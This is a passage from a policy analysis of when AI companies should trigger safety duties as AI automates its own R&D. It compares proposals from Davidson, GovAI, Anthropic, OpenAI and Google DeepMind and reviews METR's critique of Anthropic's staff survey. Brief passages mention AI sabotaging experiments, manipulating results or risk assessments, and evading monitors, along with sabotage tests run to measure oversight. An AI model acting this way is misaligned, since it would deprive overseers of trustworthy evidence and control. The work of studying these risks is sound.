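Davidson (2025) makes a stricter proposal in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as rough. Davidson sets the dangerous threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress covers better algorithms, data, prompts and tools, but not extra computing power. If the computing power needed to train a model of given ability used to halve every twelve months, at triple speed it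 would halve every four, falling to an eighth in a year. Davidson thinks tripling the speed would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI R&D tasks.

He wants companies to pause development before they get there if either of two warning signs appears and they don't already have protective measures in place.

One trigger is a doubling in the pace of a company's software progress. It is met when the company makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in eighteen months or less, and AI is a plausible cause. Davidson chose a long period so that a lucky run of discoveries would be less likely to meet the trigger. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. Companies should measure their progress every two months.

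**AI can do many research tasks alone.** This sign guards against a sudden jump from normal to triple-speed progress. A company might set ten AI R&D tasks and argue that a model unable to complete five of them could not greatly accelerate progress. The test only has to make it very implausible that a model could fail and still triple the pace, not predict the size of the speed-up.

To continue after a warning sign, a company would need security that can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and enough control over its own AI to ensure that the AI is not corrupting the development process. A responsible outside body would also have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Davidson gives somewhat lower priority to a speed limit on development, governance that can put the public interest above shareholder value, and better forecasts of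 software progress.

The measure he is least sure about would have a company use more than twice as much internal computing power to run AI for alignment research as to run it for improving capabilities, so alignment would get over two-thirds of the combined total. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Anthropic is far below that share. In a sample week in July 2026, about 12% of the computing power behind its AI-driven R&D went to safety work, according to Mint. The two categories don't match exactly, but that wouldn't explain a gap this large.

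### Measurements that could become triggers

In a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI R&D automation. They want companies to use these metrics when designing safety frameworks, but they don't specify the values at which a company should act. The metrics below seem best suited to be triggers. The feasibility ratings come from the paper.

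| Metric | What a company would record | Feasibility | Weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI R&D ability | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers or picking research ideas | High | Tests miss much of the ambiguity and length of real research |
| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take, and what human review each needs | Moderate to high | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |
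| Use of computing power | The amount that goes to internal agents, training, customers and so on | Moderate to high | Efficiency gains and customer demand also change it |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent doing research and hours spent directing or checking AI | Moderate | Changes in company priorities also shift people's time |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | Researchers may understate AI's part |
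| Defects | The share of AI outputs with faults, grouped by how closely people reviewed them | Low to moderate | People disagree about what counts as a fault in research |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments or manipulate results | Low to moderate | Agents may escape detection |

Staff surveys are easier to run than most of these, but they would make poor triggers. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated the speed-up from the latest model at up to twelve times. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

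Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while its outputs showed more defects. A framework could require that, if both measures rise for two quarters in a row, agents lose permission to launch training runs until the company has found the cause.

The remaining metrics cover headcount, misalignment tests, capital share, gains in computing efficiency, comparisons of AI with human teams, and trials of the oversight system.

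### Two openings in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no trigger at AL3 or AL4 but leaves open the possibility of one. Alongside its threshold for automated R&D, the company says that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds may be sensible and could trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards.

Anthropic does not specify those versions, but they could be adapted from its plans for the full threshold. One plan is for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems. A lighter version might cover only the agents that work on training runs. The policy also requires outside review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. An earlier trigger could require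 outside review of one section of the report.

The policy also contains a trigger based on how Anthropic uses a model. The company's Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, must cover every public model and some internal ones, including at a minimum any that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". For each model, the company must describe its evaluations and safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

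A practical advantage of such a rule is that Anthropic would only have to show that it was letting a model work without its researchers, not that the model *could* replace them. But the policy doesn't define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous", and the trigger is in effect set at AL5, which none of the company's work had reached by August. An agent that did most of a project at AL4 would not meet the condition as long as a person supervised it.

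### How the proposals line up with the levels

Clymer and colleagues, Davidson, and Anthropic's policy all define their triggers without reference to Epoch's scale. The table gives this report's own estimates of whether a company would meet each condition if most of its research were at the level shown.

| Condition | Mostly AL3 | Mostly AL4 | Mostly AL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues: agents automate most internal research | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
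| Clymer and colleagues: rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities | Very unlikely, since skilled staff choose each step | Possible, if supervision needs little skill | Possible, but not certain |
| Davidson: AI has doubled software progress | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Davidson: AI can do many research tasks alone | Possible, if staff use less than the model's full ability | Likely | Yes |
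| Davidson: AI could triple software progress | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Chan and colleagues: permission lists (no set value) | Agents carry out steps that staff choose | Agents do the job and staff approve the output | Agents act without review |
| Anthropic: large-scale, fully autonomous research | No | No | Yes, if the scale is large |

Only the conditions about permission and use follow the automation levels closely. Those about speed and ability can be met at several levels, so an automation level can't replace them. AL4 still looks like a sensible place for an early duty, because most of the conditions are possible or likely at that level and a human supervisor could still act on a warning.

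### How much time a trigger would buy

The index gives a rough idea of how much warning an AL4 trigger would provide. Suppose a company wants a safeguard ready by the time AI leads half of its research, a convenient mark that nobody has proposed as a threshold. At Anthropic, the share of research led by AI rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August.

If it keeps rising in a straight line, it gains 25 points every six months, or about 4.2 a month. The remaining 24 points take 5.8 months.

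New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve instead, with growth that is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again near the top. On this curve, the log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) for a share *s*, rise at a constant rate. They were −4.60 at 1% and −1.05 at 26%, so they rose by about 0.59 a month. At that rate, they would reach zero, which corresponds to a 50% share, after another 1.8 months.

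The same arithmetic gives the warning time for triggers at lower shares.

| AL4 share that sets off the trigger | Months until 50%, straight line | Months until 50%, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 26% | 5.8 | 1.8 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. We can't tell from the data which curve is right, because both fit any two points perfectly. The February figure was "less than 1%", so 1% is an upper bound. Starting from 0.5% would shorten the times in the last row slightly, to 5.6 and 1.5 months.

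Counting from mid-August, the logistic curve reaches 50% in early October 2026 and the straight line in early February 2027, so a newer measurement would help to distinguish them. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) gave 26% on 17 October, but that figure came from Anthropic's September report.

Infrequent measurement shortens the warning a company gets. On the logistic curve, a company with a trigger at 10% would have crossed it in mid-June. If it measured only in February and August, it would have found out two months later, after losing about half of its 3.7 months of warning. Davidson's two-monthly measurements would reduce that loss.

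The longest warning in the table is under a year, much less than the two years that Clymer and colleagues allow for most safety practices. An AL4 trigger therefore comes too late to start work on security against states, which a company would have to begin earlier, based on forecasts. The trigger suits duties that take weeks, such as extending logs, narrowing agents' permissions or commissioning a review. Under its policy, for example, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report.

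### False alarms, burdens and late alarms

A trigger at AL4 could easily go off when little has changed, because the share of tasks at that level rises if staff request more small repairs, and raters can misclassify tasks. Chan and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that AI might automate nearly every task while one remaining human activity, such as setting the direction of research, holds back the whole process. The metrics would then show high automation even though progress had sped up little. When AI took over that last activity, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved. This is a good reason to use an automation level alongside a measure of speed.

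A false alarm is more disruptive if it triggers a pause than if it triggers logging. Davidson's proposal includes pauses and covers cases where a model passes the test but the company doubts that it could accelerate research much. The company then pauses and gives the model to a few employees in a controlled trial. If the trial supports going ahead, the company reviews that decision every month for six months and prepares a new test that would make it pause again.

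The burden of compliance is a serious objection because the work tends to fall on the people who would otherwise be improving safety. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A framework with duties at every level could cause the same problem. Companies could limit the burden by using records they already need, such as permission lists, and by putting duties at one or two levels instead of all six.

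Burdens tied to automation levels also give companies a motive to report less automation than they have. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest having independent organisations corroborate the figures. Corroboration only partly helps outsiders if the evidence stays secret. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

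The hardest objection for a company starting now is that it may already have passed some intermediate triggers. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL3 or above by August, so a trigger set at that level would be met on the day it was adopted. Anthropic may also be close to Davidson's sign of doubled progress. Infobae reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR used a later baseline than Davidson and measured capabilities instead of software progress alone, so its estimate does not show that Anthropic has met his condition. But it suggests that a company adopting his rule today would need to check immediately whether it should pause.

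Most measures of automation share this weakness. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened.

A trigger on permission can avoid the delay, because the company decides when to grant it. A framework could require working monitors and an incident plan before agents may change production code or start a training run without review. The company could not reach this trigger by surprise, however fast its models improved, but agents could gain the same freedom in practice if busy engineers approved everything the agents sent them. To check for this, the company could use another of GovAI's metrics. It would instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of the research environment and count how many of the attempts the oversight system catches.

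## The case for a trigger at the replacement of expert staff

AI companies have mostly written their AI R&D thresholds in terms of jobs. A model reaches a replacement threshold when it could do the whole job of a stated class of expert staff, even if the company hasn't replaced anyone. That point usually comes later than AL4. The argument for waiting until then is that safeguards for AI that can run a research programme are very expensive, so a company should have to adopt them only for a model that clearly warrants them.

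### Whose job, and at what price

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models would cross the threshold for automated R&D if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. A dramatic acceleration of AI progress would also cross the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still treated version 3.4 as current on 12 November and found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than the August risk report.

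The cost condition makes sense because if a model could do the research only at a hundred times the cost of the staff, the company would go on employing people and little would change. But the condition also means that a model can cross the threshold without becoming more capable. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and a model doing the same work needs $20 million of computing power. The model fails the test, but it would pass if the price of running it halved twice, to $5 million. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the comparison includes the computing power for experiments, which human researchers also use and which can cost more than they do.

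The threshold applies to any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic lists energy, robotics and weapons development as examples, but for now it evaluates only AI R&D, because that work suits current models and is easier to assess.

OpenAI set its High threshold for AI self-improvement much lower than Anthropic's threshold. In the 2025 text of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable "mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The model is equated with an additional assistant, so it can reach High without replacing any existing researcher. The Critical threshold is closer to Anthropic's, since it requires either a research agent better than human scientists or a very large speed-up in progress. OpenAI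 began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this wording may change.

A model reaches the automation level in the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model might meet the first standard years before the second.

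Three invented models show how differently the thresholds work.

| What the model can do | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: automation level | Anthropic: substitution for research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a good engineering assistant to every researcher, who still chooses the experiments | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Do all the work of one research team, at the team's own cost | Depends on the effect across the company | Depends on the meaning of "any team" | Not reached |
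| Do all the work of the whole research staff, at four times their cost | Almost certainly reached | Probably not reached, because of the cost | Reached |

Anthropic's threshold requires a model to replace more people than Google DeepMind's does, but it is less strict about what the replacement costs.

OpenAI's assistant would work at about AL3 or AL4. The thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind resemble AL5, but they describe what AI could do, while Epoch's levels describe what it is doing in a particular workplace. A model might be able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff while every task there stayed at AL4 because people still approved every output. A company could also have hundreds of routine tasks at AL5 and still be far from the threshold because no model could choose its next research direction.

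### The same test in biology and cyberattack

Anthropic uses a similar test for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4 of its framework, the threshold is AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. The company defines this using a hypothetical team that has millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI better than the best models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it would let the team design and deploy a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse without recruiting one of these specialists.

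Anthropic adopted this form fairly recently. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the upper weapons threshold at substantial "uplift" to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Almost any useful tool gives some uplift, so the company had to judge how much was substantial. Under the newer wording, it has to judge whether the team still needs the specialist, which is a more definite question. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May 2026 to match the feared scenario more closely.

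Anthropic left its lower weapons threshold defined by assistance. That threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. Anthropic therefore has something like a graded scale in biology, from helping novices to substituting for the rarest experts. It has no equivalent lower step based on jobs in AI R&D.

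The weapons threshold also requires a model to fill only one role, that of the missing specialist, because the rest of the team is already there, whereas in AI R&D the model must be able to fill every research role in the company. The weapons threshold would be far less protective if it required AI to replace the whole team. The same reasoning could apply to a laboratory where everyone else's work depends on a few people.

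For cyberattacks, OpenAI's 2025 framework describes what a model can do without an expert instead of naming a job. A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks "without human intervention". A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

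The phrase "without human intervention" has the problem that Feng and colleagues raised about agents that wait for a click of approval. The alternative clause partly avoids this problem because it allows a person to be present if they supply only a goal. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in version 3.4. In 2025 it listed cyber operations as a capability to watch and said it would decide later whether a threshold was needed.

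### Why a company might wait for replacement

A job is an attractive yardstick partly because companies already know how to use it. They write job descriptions, interview candidates, grade staff and pay them accordingly. Someone who has managed junior researchers has a fair idea of what they can do, including the small things that never appear on a list of tasks. Unlike Epoch's list, a job also gives some tasks more weight than others, so a researcher who writes good memos but chooses hopeless experiments will not keep the job for long.

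The weakness of this trigger is that jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. A junior researcher might have spent 80% of her time in 2024 writing code and 20% interpreting results. By 2026, agents might write the code while she mostly checks their work and decides what they should do next. A model that could do everything in her 2024 job might fail at her 2026 job, because the company has rebuilt the job around whatever the model can't do. The threshold would therefore keep rising as models improved.

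A fixed baseline date solves much of this. OpenAI compares its model's effect with how researchers worked in 2024, and Anthropic's baseline for its weapons threshold is a world with only the best models of 2023. Anthropic's test for replacing its research staff has no date, so it presumably refers to whatever those staff are doing at the time, which increasingly means directing AI.

A stronger argument is that replacement is close to the harm people fear. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* draws on Davidson, who thinks that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the largest advances. A company with AI as good as they are could run thousands or millions of copies. Estimates of the resulting speed-up in progress, based on interviews with AI researchers, range from two to twenty times, and Davidson has considered much larger jumps. These numbers are guesses, because nobody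 has observed anything like this, but the speed-up depends on AI that can do the job without waiting for people. A company couldn't run a million copies of an agent that stops every hour to ask an engineer what to do next, because there aren't enough engineers.

Replacing expert staff also changes how far a company can trust its own safety evidence. Anthropic warns that AI systems at this threshold might be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might be good at manipulating it. Analysts would have to consider that much of the key evidence could be suspect. As long as people still do or closely direct the research, someone at the company can explain from experience where a result came from.

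The duties Anthropic recommends to the whole industry at this threshold are correspondingly heavy. A developer should make a strong argument that:

- even attackers backed by leading states could not do much more catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights
- malicious insiders could not either, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers
- nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, by design or by accident, or the models are for some other reason unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own

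Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. Its plans at the threshold are less demanding, though they include ambitious research projects to protect the company against the world's best-resourced attackers. It would be hard to justify either the standard or these plans solely on the grounds that the share of tasks at AL4 had risen by ten points.

A replacement threshold is very unlikely to trigger such duties by mistake. The model must be able to do the whole job, so the company stays below the threshold if the model can't do one important part of it, however many small repairs the company's agents make.

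A trigger set at the replacement of expert staff can fire late. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes AI that does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results, while people still decide the overall direction. The AI would remain below a replacement threshold because the company's researchers would still have a job, yet progress could speed up enormously. As an invented example, if setting the direction takes a tenth of a project's time and AI does the rest twenty times as fast, the whole project runs at 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20), or about 6.9, times its original pace.

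In November 2026 Anthropic concluded, mainly from what it expected of future models, that it had met the acceleration test in its policy. According to Zinner, the company also reported that its newest model did not seem close to replacing all its research staff. If the policy had contained only the replacement test, Anthropic would not have declared that a test had been met.

### The lower steps that disappeared

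Replacement thresholds stand out partly because companies have removed most of the steps below them. In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint. It explained that it had set the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it had since decided the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. In the same update, it added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

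By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had something close to a ladder for AI R&D, with two thresholds above a checkpoint.

| Step | What the model can do | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, without help | Aim to be at or near ASL-3 security, publish an update and start testing for the higher steps |
| AI R&D-4 | All the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely | Apply ASL-3 security and make a case that it has dealt with the risks of misaligned models |
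| AI R&D-5 | Cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling | Apply at least ASL-4 security and, the company expected, make a similar case |

The checkpoint also served as a simple test for the steps above it. If a model couldn't reliably finish an afternoon's programming, Anthropic could conclude that it couldn't replace a researcher either. Once models pass the checkpoint, the company can no longer rely on that test and has to find evidence about whether they can do a researcher's job.

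Version 2.2 also required Anthropic, after full testing, to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This would not have been a heavy burden for the entry-level threshold, because Anthropic had already activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The main new duty would have been to write a case about misalignment, covering the model's abilities, the evidence on its goals and the safeguards against it.

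Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. That same month, it found that it could no longer easily rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. The timing raises the suspicion that the company removed the threshold because a model was about to reach it. A more charitable explanation is that the rewrite changed nearly everything else in the policy too, and that Anthropic came to see the danger as the automation of large teams, which is poorly measured by whether a model can do one junior researcher's job.

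Part of the old step also remains in another form. Version 3.4 has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models used inside AI companies. A developer whose AI meets this threshold should make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage. Sabotage was also the main concern behind the case required at the entry-level step. The new threshold depends on access and reliance rather than on whether AI can do anyone's job, so it can apply while people still supervise all the work.

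Anthropic's rule for cases of doubt no longer applies to automated research. Under the current wording, the company treats the threshold for automated R&D as met if it *determines* that one of the two tests is satisfied. An inconclusive assessment would have counted as crossing the threshold in 2025, but now it may leave the company below it.

OpenAI's removal of its lower risk levels mattered less, because those levels recorded progress without restricting anything. Its first framework, of December 2023, rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category it tracked, and the company could still release a model that it rated Medium after applying safeguards. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. Outsiders lost a small but useful signal, because a move from Low to Medium had showed that a model was getting closer to those two levels.

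### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic applied a replacement threshold to Opus 4.6 when it had to decide whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, a grade the company calls L4. Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which METR examined in detail.

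The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The three-month allowance was sensible because companies often get more out of a model after release as they learn how to use it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer. The other five, or 31% of the sample, initially gave a response that implied a higher chance. Anthropic sent those five direct messages to ask what they had meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

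That was not quite right, because one of the five never directly said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but that is the company's interpretation. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

The confusion counts against the idea that a job is a familiar yardstick. The respondents were Anthropic employees answering a question about a grade in their own company, yet according to Anthropic some of them had a different threshold in mind. "Could this model replace a junior colleague?" is harder to answer than it sounds, because someone has to decide how much help the model may have, whether it must handle the worst weeks as well as the ordinary ones, and whether the colleague may use AI too.

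The small sample adds to the uncertainty. Even if Anthropic had picked the sixteen at random and all of them had clearly answered no, as many as 17% of the wider staff could still have thought that the model met the threshold, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the unclear answer counts as a yes, that limit rises to about 26%. These figures also measure only what staff believe, and a majority of researchers can be wrong about a model they have used only briefly.

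### METR's review and what followed

METR objected mainly to how the survey's answers were worded. Someone who saw a 1% chance of replacement and someone who saw a 45% chance would both have ticked the same box. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required only that a model be "unlikely" to reach a threshold, and a chance below 50% fits the ordinary meaning of that word. But Anthropic was using the answers to support a claim that catastrophic risk was very low, and answers from sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance of replacement would not support that claim.

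The reviewers also doubted that staff could judge the matter well, even with better options. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at estimating their effects. METR was especially sceptical when respondents who had spent little time with a model guessed the most that anyone could get out of it.

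It raised several smaller points about how the survey might have nudged people towards reassuring answers:

- The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and the opening told staff that their answers would be a main input to ruling the higher safety level in or out.
- The table with the crucial question asked about abilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and they may have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form.

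METR rated the framing, the follow-up and the sample size as minor issues. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Still, all three would bias the result in the same direction. If Anthropic had also questioned the eleven sceptics, some might have said that they had a harder threshold in mind than the real one.

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for automation in other dangerous fields because it expected models to automate AI research first. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of models' performance with experts' in each field. Second, the survey covered only full replacement. Anthropic's policy already had an acceleration clause, and the company was monitoring how fast its models were improving,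 but the report's case rested mainly on the claim that AI could not yet do the whole job.

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. Unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped.

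This is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but less so about the method, because months of public use can't inform a decision a company makes before release. They are even less help with a model the company keeps for its own research, where the risk from automated R&D would probably appear first.

Most of METR's suggested fixes would take little effort. Anthropic could add an answer option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or let people write any percentage. It could also ask more people, describe how long each had used the model, and word the questions neutrally. METR also wanted the company to report measures that might change before staff opinion does, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on different inputs to research.

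METR (2026) published two versions of the review. In the original, METR criticised the miscounted answer as a significant problem. It left that criticism out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report. None of the larger objections depended on the correction, and METR kept them in both versions.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review under terms that METR described as part of a pilot, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, as McCandlish explained in the post carried by ETV Bharat. The terms had changed by then. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

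## The case for a trigger on the speed of AI progress

An acceleration threshold is based on how fast AI improves, regardless of who does the research. The argument for it is that safety work takes time. Suppose a team needs six months to build and check a new set of tests for dangerous abilities. If progress doubles in speed, models gain what would normally be a year's worth of ability in that time, and the tests may be too easy by the time the team finishes them. The team has this problem whether agents did the research alone or people directed every step.

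OpenAI has described much the same danger. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports the company's warning that self-improving AI without sufficient safeguards could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and that people could then lose practical control over its development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* also gives "new challenges for human control" as a reason for tracking self-improvement.

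Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best evidence for a trigger based on speed. By METR's estimate, the pace of AI progress nearly doubled while the company's researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant.

### Double speed and five times speed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, and it must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of it, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

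OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company is now rewriting, sets a much higher bar. A model can reach the Critical threshold by being a superhuman research agent, or by causing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company would have to sustain that faster pace for several months.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has both an automation level and an acceleration level. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.

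An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, calls the fivefold threshold too permissive and notes that Anthropic chose twofold. A company that progressed at five times its old pace for three months would make fifteen months' worth of progress before it met OpenAI's condition. The critique also faults OpenAI for never defining a "generational improvement" or "several months". It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators.

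Its proposed replacement is a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This trigger would be clearer than OpenAI's wording, but it measures ability, not speed. It would also need new tests. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 350 hours.

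### Anthropic's three versions

In version 3.0 of its safety framework, from February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. This gave a fixed period for comparison, but the threshold depended on a model's potential, which a chart of AI progress can't show. The threshold was also fairly low, because most of that period came before the faster trend that Epoch AI dates from early 2024.

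Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the fixed period with a comparison between the pace of progress the company observed or expected and the pace it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". The policy also added the condition about the cause.

That left an awkward case in which progress passes the test in version 3.1 even though models are improving no faster than they used to. Suppose chips become scarce and the speed of progress would have halved, but AI tools make up the whole loss. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, so it passes.

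In July, version 3.4 added a second comparison. The pace must now also be double the fastest extended pace that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The invented cases below show the effect. In each case, a pace of 1 is that fastest earlier pace, and the other conditions are met.

| Case | Pace without AI | Actual pace | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
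|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 2 | Met | Met |
| AI exactly makes up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | Met | Not met |
| AI more than makes up for a slowdown | 0.8 | 1.8 | Met | Not met |
| Extra chips supply half of the gain | 1.5 | 2 | Not met | Not met |

Anthropic excludes the second case because the slowdown might continue to offset the help from AI, keeping progress steady. This is sensible if the worry is that overseers will run out of time, because they have as much time as before. But the slowdown might also end. If a large new data centre relieved the shortage of chips, the pace could double almost at once, and the threshold would have given the company no warning. The second case would therefore merit a light duty, such as an extra report to the board.

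Anthropic found the threshold "difficult to operationalize" largely because a company can measure how fast its models improve but can only estimate how fast they would have improved without AI, as the second column of the table shows.

The revisions also show that a trigger can serve two purposes. If the purpose is to detect progress too fast to oversee, the cause shouldn't matter, since a doubling due to more chips would leave the safety team just as far behind. Anthropic requires AI to be part of the cause because it wants to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a speedup from more chips alone would not be recursive. A framework could serve both purposes by basing its oversight duties on speed alone and applying the test of cause only to the most expensive safeguards.

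### Why doubling means 81 times

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer in a normal year might use 3 times as much computing power for training and improve its algorithms so that each unit of computing power achieves 3 times as much, making training 9 times as effective. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, making training 81 times as effective (9 × 9) rather than 18 times.

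Suppose that computing power still grows only threefold, because AI can do little in the short run to increase the supply of chips and electricity. Algorithms must then improve by a factor of 81 / 3 = 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Anthropic's threshold is therefore close to Davidson's danger point, since tripling the pace of software progress doubles the overall pace in this example. His earlier warning sign, a doubled pace of software progress, would make training 3 × 9 = 27 times as effective in a year, which is a year and a half of ordinary progress. His pause would therefore come well before Anthropic's threshold.

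The result depends on how much of ordinary progress comes from algorithms, which the example assumes is half. If the share were a third, algorithms would have to improve four times as fast to double the overall pace. If it were two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

### Why shares of work do not give speed

The R&D Automation Index doesn't measure how much AI speeds up work. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude led in August accounted for 26% of the time in a project whose steps are done one after another. If AI did all of it instantly, the project would take 74% as long and run 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, since people still have to set the tasks and check the results.

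However, the whole project can become more than 1.35 times as fast, because AI also does large parts of the work at AL3. Suppose 10% of the original time went on work that AI doesn't speed up, 64% on work now at AL3 and 26% on work now at AL4. If AI makes the AL3 work 1.1 times as fast and the AL4 work 1.5 times as fast, the project runs 1.17 times as fast. With the same shares, if AI makes the AL3 work 2 times as fast and the AL4 work 5 times as fast, the project runs 2.1 times as fast. Real research also runs many experiments in parallel, so any such estimate is even rougher.

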